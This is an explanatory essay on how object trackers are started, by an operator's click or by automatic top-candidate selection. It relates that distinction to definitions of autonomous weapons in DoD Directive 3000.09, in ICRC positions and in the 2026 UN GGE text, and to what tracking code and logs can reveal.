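# Starting an object tracker by operator click or by automatic selection: what the software reveals

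## Detectors, trackers and who picks the target

Object tracking is the part of computer vision that follows an object, such as a car, through a video. A track can begin in two ways. In a traffic control room, for example, an operator may click a white car on the screen, and the software then draws a rectangle round the car and keeps it there until the car leaves the view. The software may also select the car automatically, by applying a rule, and follow it in the same way. Someone who later watches recordings of both tracks without the mouse pointer cannot tell which one the operator started, because the two look the same.

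Ordinary security cameras already let either the operator or the software pick the target. Axis, a Swedish maker of network cameras, explains in a guide to its camera software that an operator can right-click an object to make the camera follow it, and can turn "autotracking" on or off. According to the manual for the Axis Q6044, a camera that can pan and tilt, autotracking turns the camera to follow a moving vehicle or person. If several things move at once, it follows the area with the most movement. That rule relies only on movement. More capable systems also recognise types of object, and describing them requires more terms.

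### From frame to seed

A video is a series of still images called frames. At 25 frames a second, a car that takes four seconds to cross the junction appears in 100 of them. A bounding box is a rectangle around an object in one frame. The software stores the box as four numbers. If the white car's box runs from pixel 412 to pixel 508 across the image and from 230 to 290 down it, the car is 96 pixels wide and 60 high.

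A detector is software that finds objects in one image and gives each a box, a class and a confidence score. The class is the type of object: "car", "bus", "person". The confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, and a high one means that the contents of the box closely resemble what the detector learned in training to label that way. Each object that the detector proposes in one frame is a candidate. A single frame of the junction might yield these five (the numbers are invented):

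| What is in the box | Class | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Bus at the stop | bus | 0.95 |
| White car in full view | car | 0.93 |
| Grey car in the next lane | car | 0.88 |
| Car half behind the bus | car | 0.41 |
| Reflection of a car in a shop window | car | 0.22 |

Software normally shortens such a list before using it. It discards any candidate that scores below a confidence threshold, which removes the reflection and the half-hidden car if somebody has set the threshold at 0.5. A class filter, a list of object types to keep, removes the bus if the list contains only cars. Two candidates remain, and the white car is the top candidate, meaning the one with the highest score after thresholds and filters. The bus scored higher, but it was removed by a filter that a person may have set weeks earlier, so people have some influence on the outcome even when nobody is at the screen.

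According to *ByteTraX* (2026), a paper on thresholds in tracking software, a detector's confidence score often changes for reasons unrelated to whether the object is there, and a threshold discards correct detections along with false ones. The car behind the bus, for example, could be discarded even though it is real. The score also doesn't measure importance. The white car outranks the grey one because the detector recognises it a little more easily, and a cloud over the sun could reverse the order.

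A detector handles each frame separately, so its output doesn't connect a car at pixel 412 in one frame with the same car at pixel 415 in the next. A tracker is software that makes this connection, following one or more objects from frame to frame. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes the common design, in which detection and linking are independent steps, so engineers can improve either without changing the other. For example, according to the documentation of Ultralytics, a company whose open-source detection package many developers use, users train only the detector, and the tracker links whatever the detector finds.

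A tracker that follows one object has to start somewhere. The seed is the first box given to the tracker, and it fixes what the tracker follows: with a seed round the white car it follows the white car, and with a seed round the grey car it follows the grey one. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ClickTrack*, write the whole process as

b₁, …, bₙ = T(S, b₀)

where S is the video, b₀ the seed, T the tracker and b₁ to bₙ the boxes that it draws in the frames that follow. The tracker has two inputs, the video and a box. There is no third input for where the box came from. Give the same tracker the same video and the same seed, and (unless the program contains some random element) the same boxes come out, which is why the two clips from the control room can look alike.

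A tracker needs a box to start from, but a click gives only a point. Wang and colleagues use a separate piece of software to turn the point into a box, which they pass to an existing, unaltered tracker. A click on a licence plate might mean the plate or the whole car, so they let the operator add a word such as "car". They also show that tracking success falls sharply as the first box strays from the object's true outline. This is a problem when drawing a box by hand, because the car has moved on by the time the drawing is finished. The two clips therefore match exactly only where the click and the automatic rule produce the same box, for instance because the software responds to a click by using the detector's own candidate box at that spot. Where the boxes differ, the tracks may differ too, but the cause is the shape and position of the box, and a person could have drawn either one.

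### Who supplies the seed

In operator designation, a person chooses the specific object that becomes the seed, as when the operator in the control room clicks on the white car. In autonomous selection, the software chooses it, using a rule such as "take the top candidate".

Wang and colleagues compare three ways of starting a tracker (a detector, a description in words, and a click). One of their complaints about the detector is that it returns several boxes, so somebody still has to indicate the right one. Operator selection and automatic selection differ at exactly this step. The tracker needs one seed, and either a person or a rule has to choose it from the detector's candidates. Everything before and after that choice can be identical in the two modes.

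Autonomous selection is narrower than automatic tracking, because many trackers follow everything in view. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) builds on a simple baseline tracker that works without human input. It starts a new track from any high-scoring candidate that matches no existing track, and confirms the track once it has lasted a minimum number of frames. At a busy junction, such a tracker might follow forty cars at once without giving any of them priority. Target selection happens when a person or a rule singles out one of the forty. Opening tracks without human input is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a program also picks targets.

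### Why the difference matters for weapons

Who selects the target matters very little when software tracks a car on a road, but it matters a great deal with weapons, because most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that no definition is universally accepted and that the most cited one comes from Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense. The 2023 version, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ...". It defines a semi-autonomous system as one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

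The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws a similar line. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, sensor readings that match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, trigger the strike. Autonomy in "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined does not count, so a click followed by automatic tracking would fall outside the definition. In September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE), which met under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted a characterization that also names selection, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains.

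Selection matters because it affects what the user knows about the target in advance. According to the ICRC (2026), the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike. The control room has a harmless version of the same problem. An operator who clicks the white car knows which car the software will follow, but one who switches on "take the top candidate" and leaves the room knows only that the software will follow something the detector labels a car, which could be a reflection.

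The control-room terms need two qualifications when applied to weapons. First, the weapons definitions cover both selecting and engaging a target, and the origin of a seed bears only on selecting. A traffic camera, for example, selects cars without engaging them. Second, a weapon whose software proposes a target for a person to approve or refuse differs from one that needs no approval. Finding autonomous selection in a tracking program is therefore not enough to classify the weapon that carries it.

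The American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons does not exactly match the distinction between an operator's click and a software rule. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the operator selects the formation and the software picks the tank, the selection is autonomous by the definitions above, since the software chose the specific object, yet the directive could still class the weapon as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticizes the Pentagon for never making clear how tightly bounded such a group must be, and questions what happens when the formation scatters before the weapons arrive. The wording may change, because a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

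### Capability and mode in use

A system's capability, meaning what it is able to do, can differ from the mode in use on a given occasion. For example, a camera may have an autotracking option that can select a car by itself, but if the operator had turned that option off and clicked the car, the system did not select that target.

Some weapons can also work with or without an operator. The ICRC lists close-in weapon systems (such as automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship) and active protection systems (which do a similar job for armoured vehicles) among existing autonomous weapons, but notes that some of these weapons only "have modes" that work autonomously. Just Security reports that armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, although the weapons can operate without an operator. One of its examples is the Altius, a drone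 from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision on whether to engage.

STM, the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, says that a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report said the drone may have been used in Libya against convoys and retreating forces with no data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. STM disputes this. Knowing everything the drone can do would not settle the disagreement, which is about what it did in Libya.

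Definitions of autonomous weapons differ in whether they refer to what a weapon can do or to how it is meant or allowed to be used. "Can select" in the American definition refers to capability, as does the scope of the directive, which in the DoD's published text includes guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". The phrase "intended to only engage" refers to purpose. Just Security describes a weapon as fully autonomous if it is "able and authorized" to select and engage targets without human intervention, which requires both capability and permission. If a weapon has an automatic selection function but standing orders forbid its use, the weapon meets the "can" test and fails the "able and authorized" test, even though its software is the same in both cases.

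Proof that the software chose the object on one occasion also proves that it can. But even if a person clicked on a thousand occasions, the software may still be able to choose, because the operators may never have used the automatic option. If an inspector can establish that a version of the software has no way to start a track without a person, then a person started every track while that version was running, though later versions may differ.

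Different kinds of evidence can therefore establish different things. Source code is evidence of what the examined version can do. So is a recovered weapon with readable software, but it is much weaker evidence of what happened in the weapon's last minutes unless some record of them survived. Settings fall between capability and use. An auto-lock flag, which lets the software start a track without operator input, shows what the system was permitted to do when someone read the setting, which may not be the moment of interest. Experiments on civilian video can test whether the way a track starts leaves any trace in the track itself, and treaty records show which of the two questions governments have chosen to regulate. The most direct evidence of the mode in use is a log, provided that it records where each seed came from. A log that holds only the boxes from b₁ onwards is not enough, because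 a click and a rule that supply the same seed lead to the same boxes.

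## What the 2026 United Nations text counts as machine selection

The wording of a rule determines whether an investigator has to show what a weapon can do or what it did on a particular day. Governments in the GGE agreed on one such wording on 4 September 2026, when they adopted the group's final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus. Paragraph 25, as EJIL: Talk! quotes it, covers any weapon or set of weapons combined with technological components "operating together". It applies if the combination is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

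Delegates called this a working characterization. The Czech delegation explained that it was meant to identify which systems the talks covered, without fixing a final legal definition. After the opening words, subparagraph (a) deals with targets that people determine, (b) keeps a weapon inside the characterization even if a particular use of it kills nobody, and (c) leaves the wording open to later change.

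### Describing targets and determining one

Under subparagraph (a), a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person designs, programs or otherwise determines a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It falls outside the characterization when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". Singapore's delegate read out that wording on 1 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition, and the United Nations (2026) transcript of the previous afternoon is missing the word "not" from Mexico's version of the same sentence, which reverses the exclusion.

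Someone in the traffic control room who sets the class filter to "car" and the confidence threshold to 0.5 has determined characteristics. The white car then becomes the top candidate, although nobody has decided on it. A weapon that worked this way would stay inside the characterization, however carefully a person had chosen the settings. If the operator clicked on the white car instead, the weapon would fall outside it, because the click determines a specific target.

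Groups are harder to judge. Norway's delegate gave two examples of what the exclusion covers: an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, and a particular convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. The tanks in the convoy have a clear common identity because they are in one place at one time, so the operator doesn't have to single out each one. Sharing a trait, such as being enemy vehicles, does not make targets a specific group. Norway added that three known combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group either, even if the operator had identified all three.

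Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, recorded its understanding of the phrase a few hours before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified. If they give the system only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon still falls within the characterization. This supports Norway's convoy example but leaves the case of the three combatants unclear, since an operator who has picked out all three has arguably determined a group.

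Several delegations wanted to go further and change "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets". Bangladesh argued that this wording would make clear that a human had determined each target within the group. The Chair had chosen the original wording deliberately. He said the other version would treat the members as individual targets, making the word "group" redundant.

His choice means that if an operator marks a convoy and the software picks the tank, the exclusion applies because a person determined the group. The American directive can similarly class such a weapon as semi-autonomous. To decide such a case, an investigator would need to know not only that the software chose the tank, but also what the operator marked and whether the software could pick a tank outside that group.

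### "Can", "to" and the purpose of the design

In its last week, the GGE argued over the verb in the opening words and over whether the exclusion should require more than a determined target. Six delegations took these positions on 31 August and 1 September:

| Delegation | Wording before "identify, select and engage" | Extra condition for the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "can" | Circumstances of engagement |
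| Germany | "can" | Leaned towards circumstances |
| Norway | "can" | Circumstances of engagement |
| Belgium | "can" | None |
| Israel | "to" | Preferred none, but was considering British and American proposals |
| China | Wanted a test of design purpose | None, or time as an optional factor |

Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a system that "can" identify, select and engage a target. On 31 August the Chair proposed components "that operate together to" do these things with lethal force. The United Kingdom objected that this wording left no room for subparagraph (b), which covers uses that injure people or destroy objects without killing anyone. Ireland worried that readers might take "to" as referring to the designers' intent. Israel preferred "to" because it thought the word tied the components more closely to the functions that characterize the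 system.

China wanted to limit the characterization to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device that lights up or marks a battlefield and might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill somebody. The Chair answered that intentions are not always clear and that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose. He cited the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be a very effective anti-tank weapon.

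The adopted words, "is capable of", are close to "can". According to the understanding that the Chair recorded on 4 September, they govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The system's design purpose and primary function do not decide the matter. The group considered proposals to rely on them but did not adopt any.

These differences matter for a weapon that has both modes, such as one whose operators normally click on a target but whose software also has an auto-lock flag. Under "capable of" or "can", the weapon meets the opening words even if nobody has ever switched the flag on, so code or a test that shows a working automatic mode would be good evidence. Under "to", its manufacturer could argue that the components operate together to follow whatever the operator clicks, and that the automatic mode is incidental. The Chinese wording would have shifted the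 argument to whether the designers primarily intended the weapon to kill people, so a weapon built to destroy vehicles might not have been covered in either mode.

The exclusion in subparagraph (a) complicates this result because it applies "when" personnel determine the target, which they do in a particular attack. On one reading, a weapon with both modes is outside the characterization when its operator clicks on the target and inside it when the software takes the top candidate, so an investigator would have to prove which mode was in use. On another reading, the characterization applies to the weapon itself, and the exclusion removes only weapons that always need a person to determine the target. It would then be enough to prove that the weapon can select a target without a person.

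The Chair's statement that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing" favours the second reading. The Czech delegation argued that, besides the system's architecture, it also mattered what people and the machine each did in a particular operational context, which favours the other reading. The word "when" fits the Czech view better. The Chair's understanding is more authoritative as a record of how the group proceeded, but he was explaining the opening words and did not discuss a weapon that switches between modes.

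Proving capability may also require looking beyond the weapon. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, and the Chair replaced this with "operating together", which he thought was simpler and meant the same. Aurel Sari, the legal scholar who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, doubts that it does. He notes that in a network, one sensor may supply data that a second unit analyses and a third uses to strike, and that the units involved may change with the circumstances. Pakistan accepted the new phrase on the understanding that it covers components spread across separate units. If a detector runs on a ground computer and sends a seed to a weapon that carries only a tracker, an inspector who examines only the weapon will not find the software that selects the target.

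### When does a click stop being enough?

A person may determine a target long before the weapon strikes it. Ireland argued that an operator's original assessment of a specific target loses value the longer a system operates. Brazil had proposed wording to deal with this, and the Chair responded by adding "and the moment of engagement" to the exclusion. He was thinking of systems that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets.

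Turkey objected that, under the new words, personnel would have to determine the time as well as the target to keep a weapon outside the characterization. A loitering munition (a weapon that waits in the air before it strikes) might then count as autonomous even though a human had designated its target. Pakistan read the words the same way and welcomed them for that reason. Belgium, by contrast, feared that the addition would help autonomous weapons escape the characterization. Turkey was right logically, since adding a condition to an exclusion narrows it. Belgium's worry makes more sense if a very loose condition could satisfy the test, as in a case Bangladesh described, where a person sets a broad time window and the system decides when to strike within it.

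The United Kingdom thought "moment" too strict, because nobody determines the precise moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided munition meets its target. It proposed "circumstances of engagement", and Norway agreed. Germany said that "circumstances" might fit better. The United States suggested "the timing of the attack", which would require planners to think about time without naming an instant. Israel thought the essential question was who determines the target, and wanted the reference to the moment deleted. China noted that weapons set off by their targets have existed since the First World War, so the condition would cover many weapons that are not autonomous. It would accept the moment only as a factor that people may take into account.

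Singapore also saw a problem with the British proposal. An operator can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine them, since the weather may change and the enemy may move. Singapore therefore suggested that personnel should "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack", and South Korea supported this.

These proposals affect selection by operator click. They make no difference when a weapon takes the top candidate from a general category, because nobody has determined a specific target and the exclusion already fails. With no added condition, a click on the white car is sufficient, even if the software follows the car for an hour before anything happens. If the operator must also determine the moment, the same click is insufficient whenever the software determines when to engage. Under the American wording, it would be necessary to know what time limits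 the operator had considered. "Circumstances" would raise the broadest questions, such as whether the car had since driven from an empty road into a crowded street.

A log that recorded only whether the seed came from the operator or the software could therefore be enough to classify the selection under the shortest wording, but not under the others. The Chair's recorded understandings of 4 September do not address time or circumstances. An investigator would have to check whether the adopted sentence includes a condition on either before treating a click as sufficient.

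### American wording

Directive 3000.09 refers to individual targets and specific target groups, nearly the same unit of selection as in paragraph 25. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the directive's definition of an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Under this definition, a program that approves a seed is not an operator, even if a person would otherwise have approved it. The paper, written in August 2026, still cites the directive's 25 January 2023 version.

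A weapon that can select targets automatically, but that its makers intend only for use with operator clicks, seems to fit both of the American directive's definitions. It is autonomous by capability and semi-autonomous by purpose. Evidence of intention, such as a manual or an order forbidding the automatic mode, could therefore matter under the directive, but it has no bearing on whether the weapon fits the opening words of paragraph 25 of the UN text.

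A 2026 US Senate bill, S. 4697, uses the phrase "identify, select, or engage". Because of the "or", one of these functions would be enough, whereas the UN wording requires a system to be capable of all three. Read by itself, the Senate phrase could cover a system in which the detector identifies vehicles and a person always clicks on one of them, because the software does the identifying. An investigator would then have much less to prove, but a finding that the system met the definition would no longer establish whether a person or the software picked the target.

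### Selection as a series of steps

In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that all these texts oversimplify selection by treating it as something that either a person or a machine does. Selecting means choosing between alternatives by some criterion, and armed forces do it in stages. NATO's targeting procedure starts with the kinds of target that political leaders permit, then narrows the possibilities until somebody approves particular targets. Even where a weapon finds its own target, people have already chosen the category of target, built the profile that the software matches against and set how close a match must be. Sari concludes that the useful question is which of these tasks people perform before activation and which they hand to the machine.

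This question matters because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack, a task he calls individuation. He writes that someone can know rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van.

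A person who starts the tracker with a click can complete all four tasks before the weapon sets off. The software may still have contributed, for example by drawing boxes around the cars on the operator's screen and leaving out the car half hidden behind the bus. The operator then chooses among the cars the detector left, but can still examine the white car and decide that it is the right one.

When the software picks the top candidate, people have already done part of the work by setting the class filter and the confidence threshold. The software then gathers the information, scores the match and selects one object. Sari therefore argues that the individual target is singled out only after activation, so the person who switched the system on could not have finished verifying it at that point. He names two existing weapons that divide the work in this way, the Harpy and the SPICE-250.

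The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgments and cannot delegate them to a machine process. Since an autonomous weapon chooses its target after activation, users must make those judgments beforehand. As Sari describes the ICRC's position, the attack begins at activation, and the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, over the whole area and period of its operation. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use.

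The two views lead to nearly the same result when an operator clicks on a vehicle, because the person can judge that particular vehicle, but they differ sharply when the software selects the top candidate. Under the ICRC's approach, the user would have to judge every vehicle that the detector might rank first, including the grey car and any car that arrives ten minutes later. Sari replies that there is nothing yet to classify at activation. He adds that the ICRC itself expects attackers to keep checking information during an attack, and that only the machine can do this in a system that selects its own targets. He argues that a ban on delegating any legal determination, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

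The ICRC's limits partly answer him. If a weapon operates briefly over a stretch of sea that contains only warships, a user can reasonably judge in advance that any ship it selects will be a lawful target. This answer becomes weaker as the area contains more other things. On a public road, a score of 0.93 for "car" does not show who owns the car or what it is doing there. Sari would allow people to delegate a verification task only where they can anticipate how the system will perform it and account for the result afterwards. A detector that can identify an object only as a car would fail that test on most roads.

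Despite this disagreement, the ICRC and Sari both supported the basic line in paragraph 25. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft characterization "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it. Sari wanted the group to keep subparagraph (a) because it draws the boundary at the specific target, where the duty to verify also applies. He also advised dropping the verb "identify" because he regards identification as part of selection, but the group kept it.

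### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where member states decide what happens next. At a preparatory meeting in September, according to a United Nations transcript, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol based on the agreed elements. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Turkey had already put on record that the report creates no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. That reading would limit the report's usefulness to an inspector looking for an automatic mode.

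The conference ended on 21 November after overnight talks. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the 128 member states agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Some states had objected to the word "negotiate", and "elaborate" was the compromise. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) notes that the delegates could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The coming talks may therefore produce a treaty or a non-binding text, and subparagraph (c) allows the states to change the characterization as they proceed.

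## What the code shows, from camera frame to track

Paragraph 25 distinguishes targets that people determine from targets that a machine selects. In a tracking program, that difference can be a few lines of code, with the rest of the program working the same way in both modes. Following one frame of traffic video through an ordinary open-source program shows where those lines are and whether the track shows any sign of them. Ultralytics' package is a good example because the company documents its steps and settings in detail. The package's detectors belong to the YOLO ("you only look once") family, which find all the objects in an image in a single pass.

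### From the detector's output to the seed

The detector turns each frame into a table with one row per object. According to Ultralytics, each row holds six values: four for the edges of the box, one for the confidence score and one for the class. Once a tracker is running, a seventh value gives the object's track ID, a number that should stay the same from frame to frame. No column records who selected the object, so the detector's table for a given frame is the same whether or not an operator is about to click.

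Two settings can then shorten the table. The confidence threshold defaults to 0.25, which would keep a half-hidden car that scores 0.41. The class filter is off by default, so the program returns every type of object the detector has learned to recognise until someone supplies a list. If the operator can click only on what remains in the table, these settings limit the operator as much as the automatic rule.

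Detectors also tend to draw several boxes around the same object. Most programs delete the extra ones by non-maximum suppression, which compares boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

Suppose the detector draws a second box around the white car, the same size as the first but 6 pixels further right and 2 pixels lower, with a score of 0.81. Each box covers 96 × 60 = 5,760 pixels. They share 90 × 58 = 5,220 pixels and together cover 6,300, so their IoU is 5,220 / 6,300, or about 0.83. This is above Ultralytics' default limit of 0.5, so the program keeps the box that scored 0.93 and deletes the other.

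Programs differ in how they remove duplicates. According to Roboflow's *Prediction Parameters*, the documentation of another computer-vision toolkit, the software by default removes duplicates only within a class. A delivery van could therefore have one box labelled "car" and another labelled "truck", and a click on the van would fall inside both. Ultralytics' newer detectors have an optional mode that needs no duplicate removal, so a program that lacks this step may use a newer design.

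Ranking comes next, although most detection software ranks candidates whether or not it selects a target. Non-maximum suppression compares the scores of overlapping boxes, and programs usually cap the number of detections per image (300 by default in Ultralytics' package) by keeping the highest scores. Sorting candidates by score is therefore normal even in a program where a person always clicks to choose the target. The code that matters for autonomous selection is the line that passes the top candidate to the tracker as a seed without operator input.

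For operator designation, Wang and colleagues add their point-to-box step to the tracking formula:

b = T(S, R(p₀))

where p₀ is the clicked point and R is the software that produces a box from it. R estimates how far the object extends from the point in each direction. If the operator clicks on the white car at pixel (460, 262), and R estimates 48 pixels to the left, 32 up, 48 to the right and 28 down, the seed runs from 412 to 508 across and from 230 to 290 down. In autonomous selection, the corresponding formula is

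b = T(S, top(D(I₀)))

where I₀ is the frame in which the track starts, D(I₀) is the shortened list of candidates and "top" picks the top candidate. T is the same in both formulas.

Many click-based systems use a detector too. *CAT* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical arrangement as a tracker combined with either a detector or an interactive model, which supplies the first box from the clicked point. With a detector, the program can find the candidate whose box contains the click, so manual and automatic selection use the same list.

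Yuan and colleagues criticise these arrangements partly because a predefined rule often has to choose the final box from several candidates. The software may therefore still make part of the selection after a click. When an operator clicks on the van with two boxes, the operator has chosen the vehicle, and the rule determines only which box to use. The rule has more influence where objects overlap. If a cyclist is passing in front of the van, the rule may determine whether the tracker follows the cyclist or the van.

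### Two families of tracker

In *TAO*, a collection of videos for testing trackers, Dave, Khurana and colleagues (2020) note that researchers divide object tracking by how tracks start. Multi-object trackers find and follow every object from a fixed list of classes. User-initialized trackers follow any object a user has marked, whatever its class. The two kinds of tracker arose from different needs and usually work differently.

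Most multi-object trackers match new detections to predicted positions. Many of them, including ByteTrack, are modeled on SORT (Simple Online and Realtime Tracking). Ultralytics' *Track Objects with ByteTrack, BoT-SORT, and TrackTrack*, a lesson for developers, explains how this works. For each track, a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating position and speed from imperfect measurements) predicts where the object should be in the next frame. The tracker then pairs the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes, mainly by how much they overlap.

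If the left edge of the white car's box was at pixel 412 and then at 415, for example, the filter would predict a position near 418. If the detector then finds a car at 417, its box overlaps the predicted one almost completely, so the tracker attaches the detection to the white car's track and updates its estimate of the car's speed. If no detection matches, the tracker keeps the track for a while in case the car reappears. ByteTrack's default in Ultralytics' package is 30 frames, or 1.2 seconds at 25 frames a second.

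ByteTrack first tries to match high-scoring detections to existing tracks, then compares the remaining tracks with low-scoring detections. This helps when a car passes behind a bus and its score falls for a few frames. A weak detection can extend an existing track, but Ultralytics notes that it cannot start a new one. Whether an object gets a track therefore depends on a separate threshold for new tracks.

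That threshold can have a large effect. In the Ultralytics lesson, three trackers processed the same 62-frame clip of about 30 pedestrians with the same detector. ByteTrack found 32 people and BoT-SORT, a relative that also corrects for camera movement, found 33. The package's default tracker, TrackTrack, found only 9. It starts a track only when a detection scores above 0.7, and only 17% of the detections in this clip did. With that threshold lowered to 0.35 and the matching thresholds also lowered, TrackTrack found 27. Under the default settings, neither an operator who could click only on existing tracks nor an automatic rule choosing among them could have selected most of the people in the square.

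User-initialized trackers work from a stored image of the seed, often called a template. As Dave and colleagues describe them, they learn to measure how similar two patches of an image are, and then look in each new frame for the patch that is closest to the one marked at the start. To make this easier, the best ones search only near the object's last position. A tracker of this kind follows the white car in three steps:

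1. It crops the area around b₀ from the first frame and stores it as the template.
2. In the next frame, it crops a larger area around the car's last position.
3. It compares the two crops, draws a box around the best match and repeats the search from there.

STARK, the tracker that Wang and colleagues combined with their click software, makes the comparison with a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate every part of one image to every part of another. Later trackers such as OSTrack process the template and the search area together in a single network from the start. Yuan and colleagues say this makes the network better at telling the target from other things, and they built CAT on OSTrack and a later tracker, ODTrack.

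A template tracker needs no list of classes. It can follow a licence plate, a kite or a patch of paint if a person or a program supplies the first box. That box matters more to a template tracker than to a matching tracker. If the first box around a car is too large, the template includes a strip of road, and the tracker may later treat the road as part of the car. Yuan and colleagues warn that errors in the first box accumulate as tracking continues. A matching tracker gets a new box from the detector whenever it finds a match, so a slightly wrong first box usually has little effect after a few frames.

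Whether the code uses a template tracker or a matching tracker is weak evidence of whether an operator or an automatic rule supplies the seed. Dave and colleagues tested both kinds on videos with 833 categories of object and gave the user-initialized trackers a correct starting box for every object. Those trackers still did only moderately better than a simple tracker that linked detections. Trackers have improved a great deal since 2020, but an engineer could reasonably use either kind with a click or with an automatic rule.

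### One traffic frame, three ways to start

This example reuses the control-room frame, without the reflection in the shop window and with the same threshold of 0.5 and cars-only filter. The new column gives the left, top, right and bottom edges of each box in pixels. These values are also invented.

| Object | Class | Score | Box | After threshold and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus at the stop | bus | 0.95 | 120, 150, 330, 290 | Removed by the class filter |
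| White car | car | 0.93 | 412, 230, 508, 290 | Top candidate |
| Grey car | car | 0.88 | 560, 228, 652, 286 | Remains, in second place |
| Car half behind the bus | car | 0.41 | 326, 236, 372, 288 | Removed by the threshold |

Suppose the program uses the candidate box that contains the clicked point, and that its tracker is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output. The white car moves 3 pixels to the right in each frame and the grey car moves 4 pixels to the left. The next table shows the left and right edges of the box for three runs on the same video.

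| How the track starts | Seed b₀ | Next frame b₁ | Frame after that b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator clicks at (460, 262), on the white car | 412–508 | 415–511 | 418–514 |
| Operator clicks at (600, 255), on the grey car | 560–652 | 556–648 | 552–644 |
| Software takes the top candidate | 412–508 | 415–511 | 418–514 |

The click on the white car and the automatic start give the same result in every frame. This does not depend on the type of tracker. Any tracker of this sort begins by setting up some internal record of the object, such as a template or an estimate of position and speed. Call this record s₀. It then processes the frames one at a time:

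s₀ = start(I₀, b₀)

(bₜ, sₜ) = step(Iₜ, sₜ₋₁)

Here Iₜ is the frame at time t, and "start" and "step" are the tracker's procedures. If two runs have the same first frame and the same b₀, they have the same s₀. Given the same second frame, they then produce the same b₁ and s₁, and the same reasoning applies to every later frame. The track alone, however long it is, therefore cannot show whether an operator or the software chose the car.

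Yuan and colleagues' software shows that the starting step can be completely separate from tracking. They kept an existing tracker unchanged and added a module that turns a click into a box, which increased the number of parameters by 10.6%. The module runs only at the start. The original tracker then follows the object as it would with a box from any other source.

A track on the grey car is more informative, because it shows that the rule "take the top candidate", with these settings and in this frame, did not start the track. It does not prove that a person did. Another rule, such as "take the car nearest the centre of the image", might have picked the grey car, or the same rule might have picked it a second earlier if it had the higher score then.

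A track on the white car is slight evidence that the software selected the car automatically. If an operator were equally likely to click on either car, the track would double the odds in favour of the automatic rule, because the rule would pick the white car every time and the operator only half of the time. If ten separate tracks all started on the top candidate of two, an operator choosing at random would match that pattern only once in 1,024 times. The real shift in the odds would be smaller, perhaps much smaller, because operators tend to click on objects that are large, clear and in full view, and detectors tend to give those objects high scores as well. Calculating the shift would require a record of the other candidates at each start.

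### When the seeds are not identical

The argument relies on conditions that a real system may not meet, most obviously that the two boxes are the same. If the program draws a new box around the clicked point, as Wang and colleagues' software does, the seed might run from 409 to 511 while the detector's box runs from 412 to 508. With a matching tracker, the difference fades within a few frames as the detector supplies new boxes, but with a template tracker it may persist for the whole track because the template contains slightly more road. Someone with the video and the software could perhaps work out which box started the track. That would identify the software that drew the box, but it is a good clue to the mode only if the automatic rule never uses the point-to-box step, and a program could pass the centre of the top candidate to that step as if it were a click.

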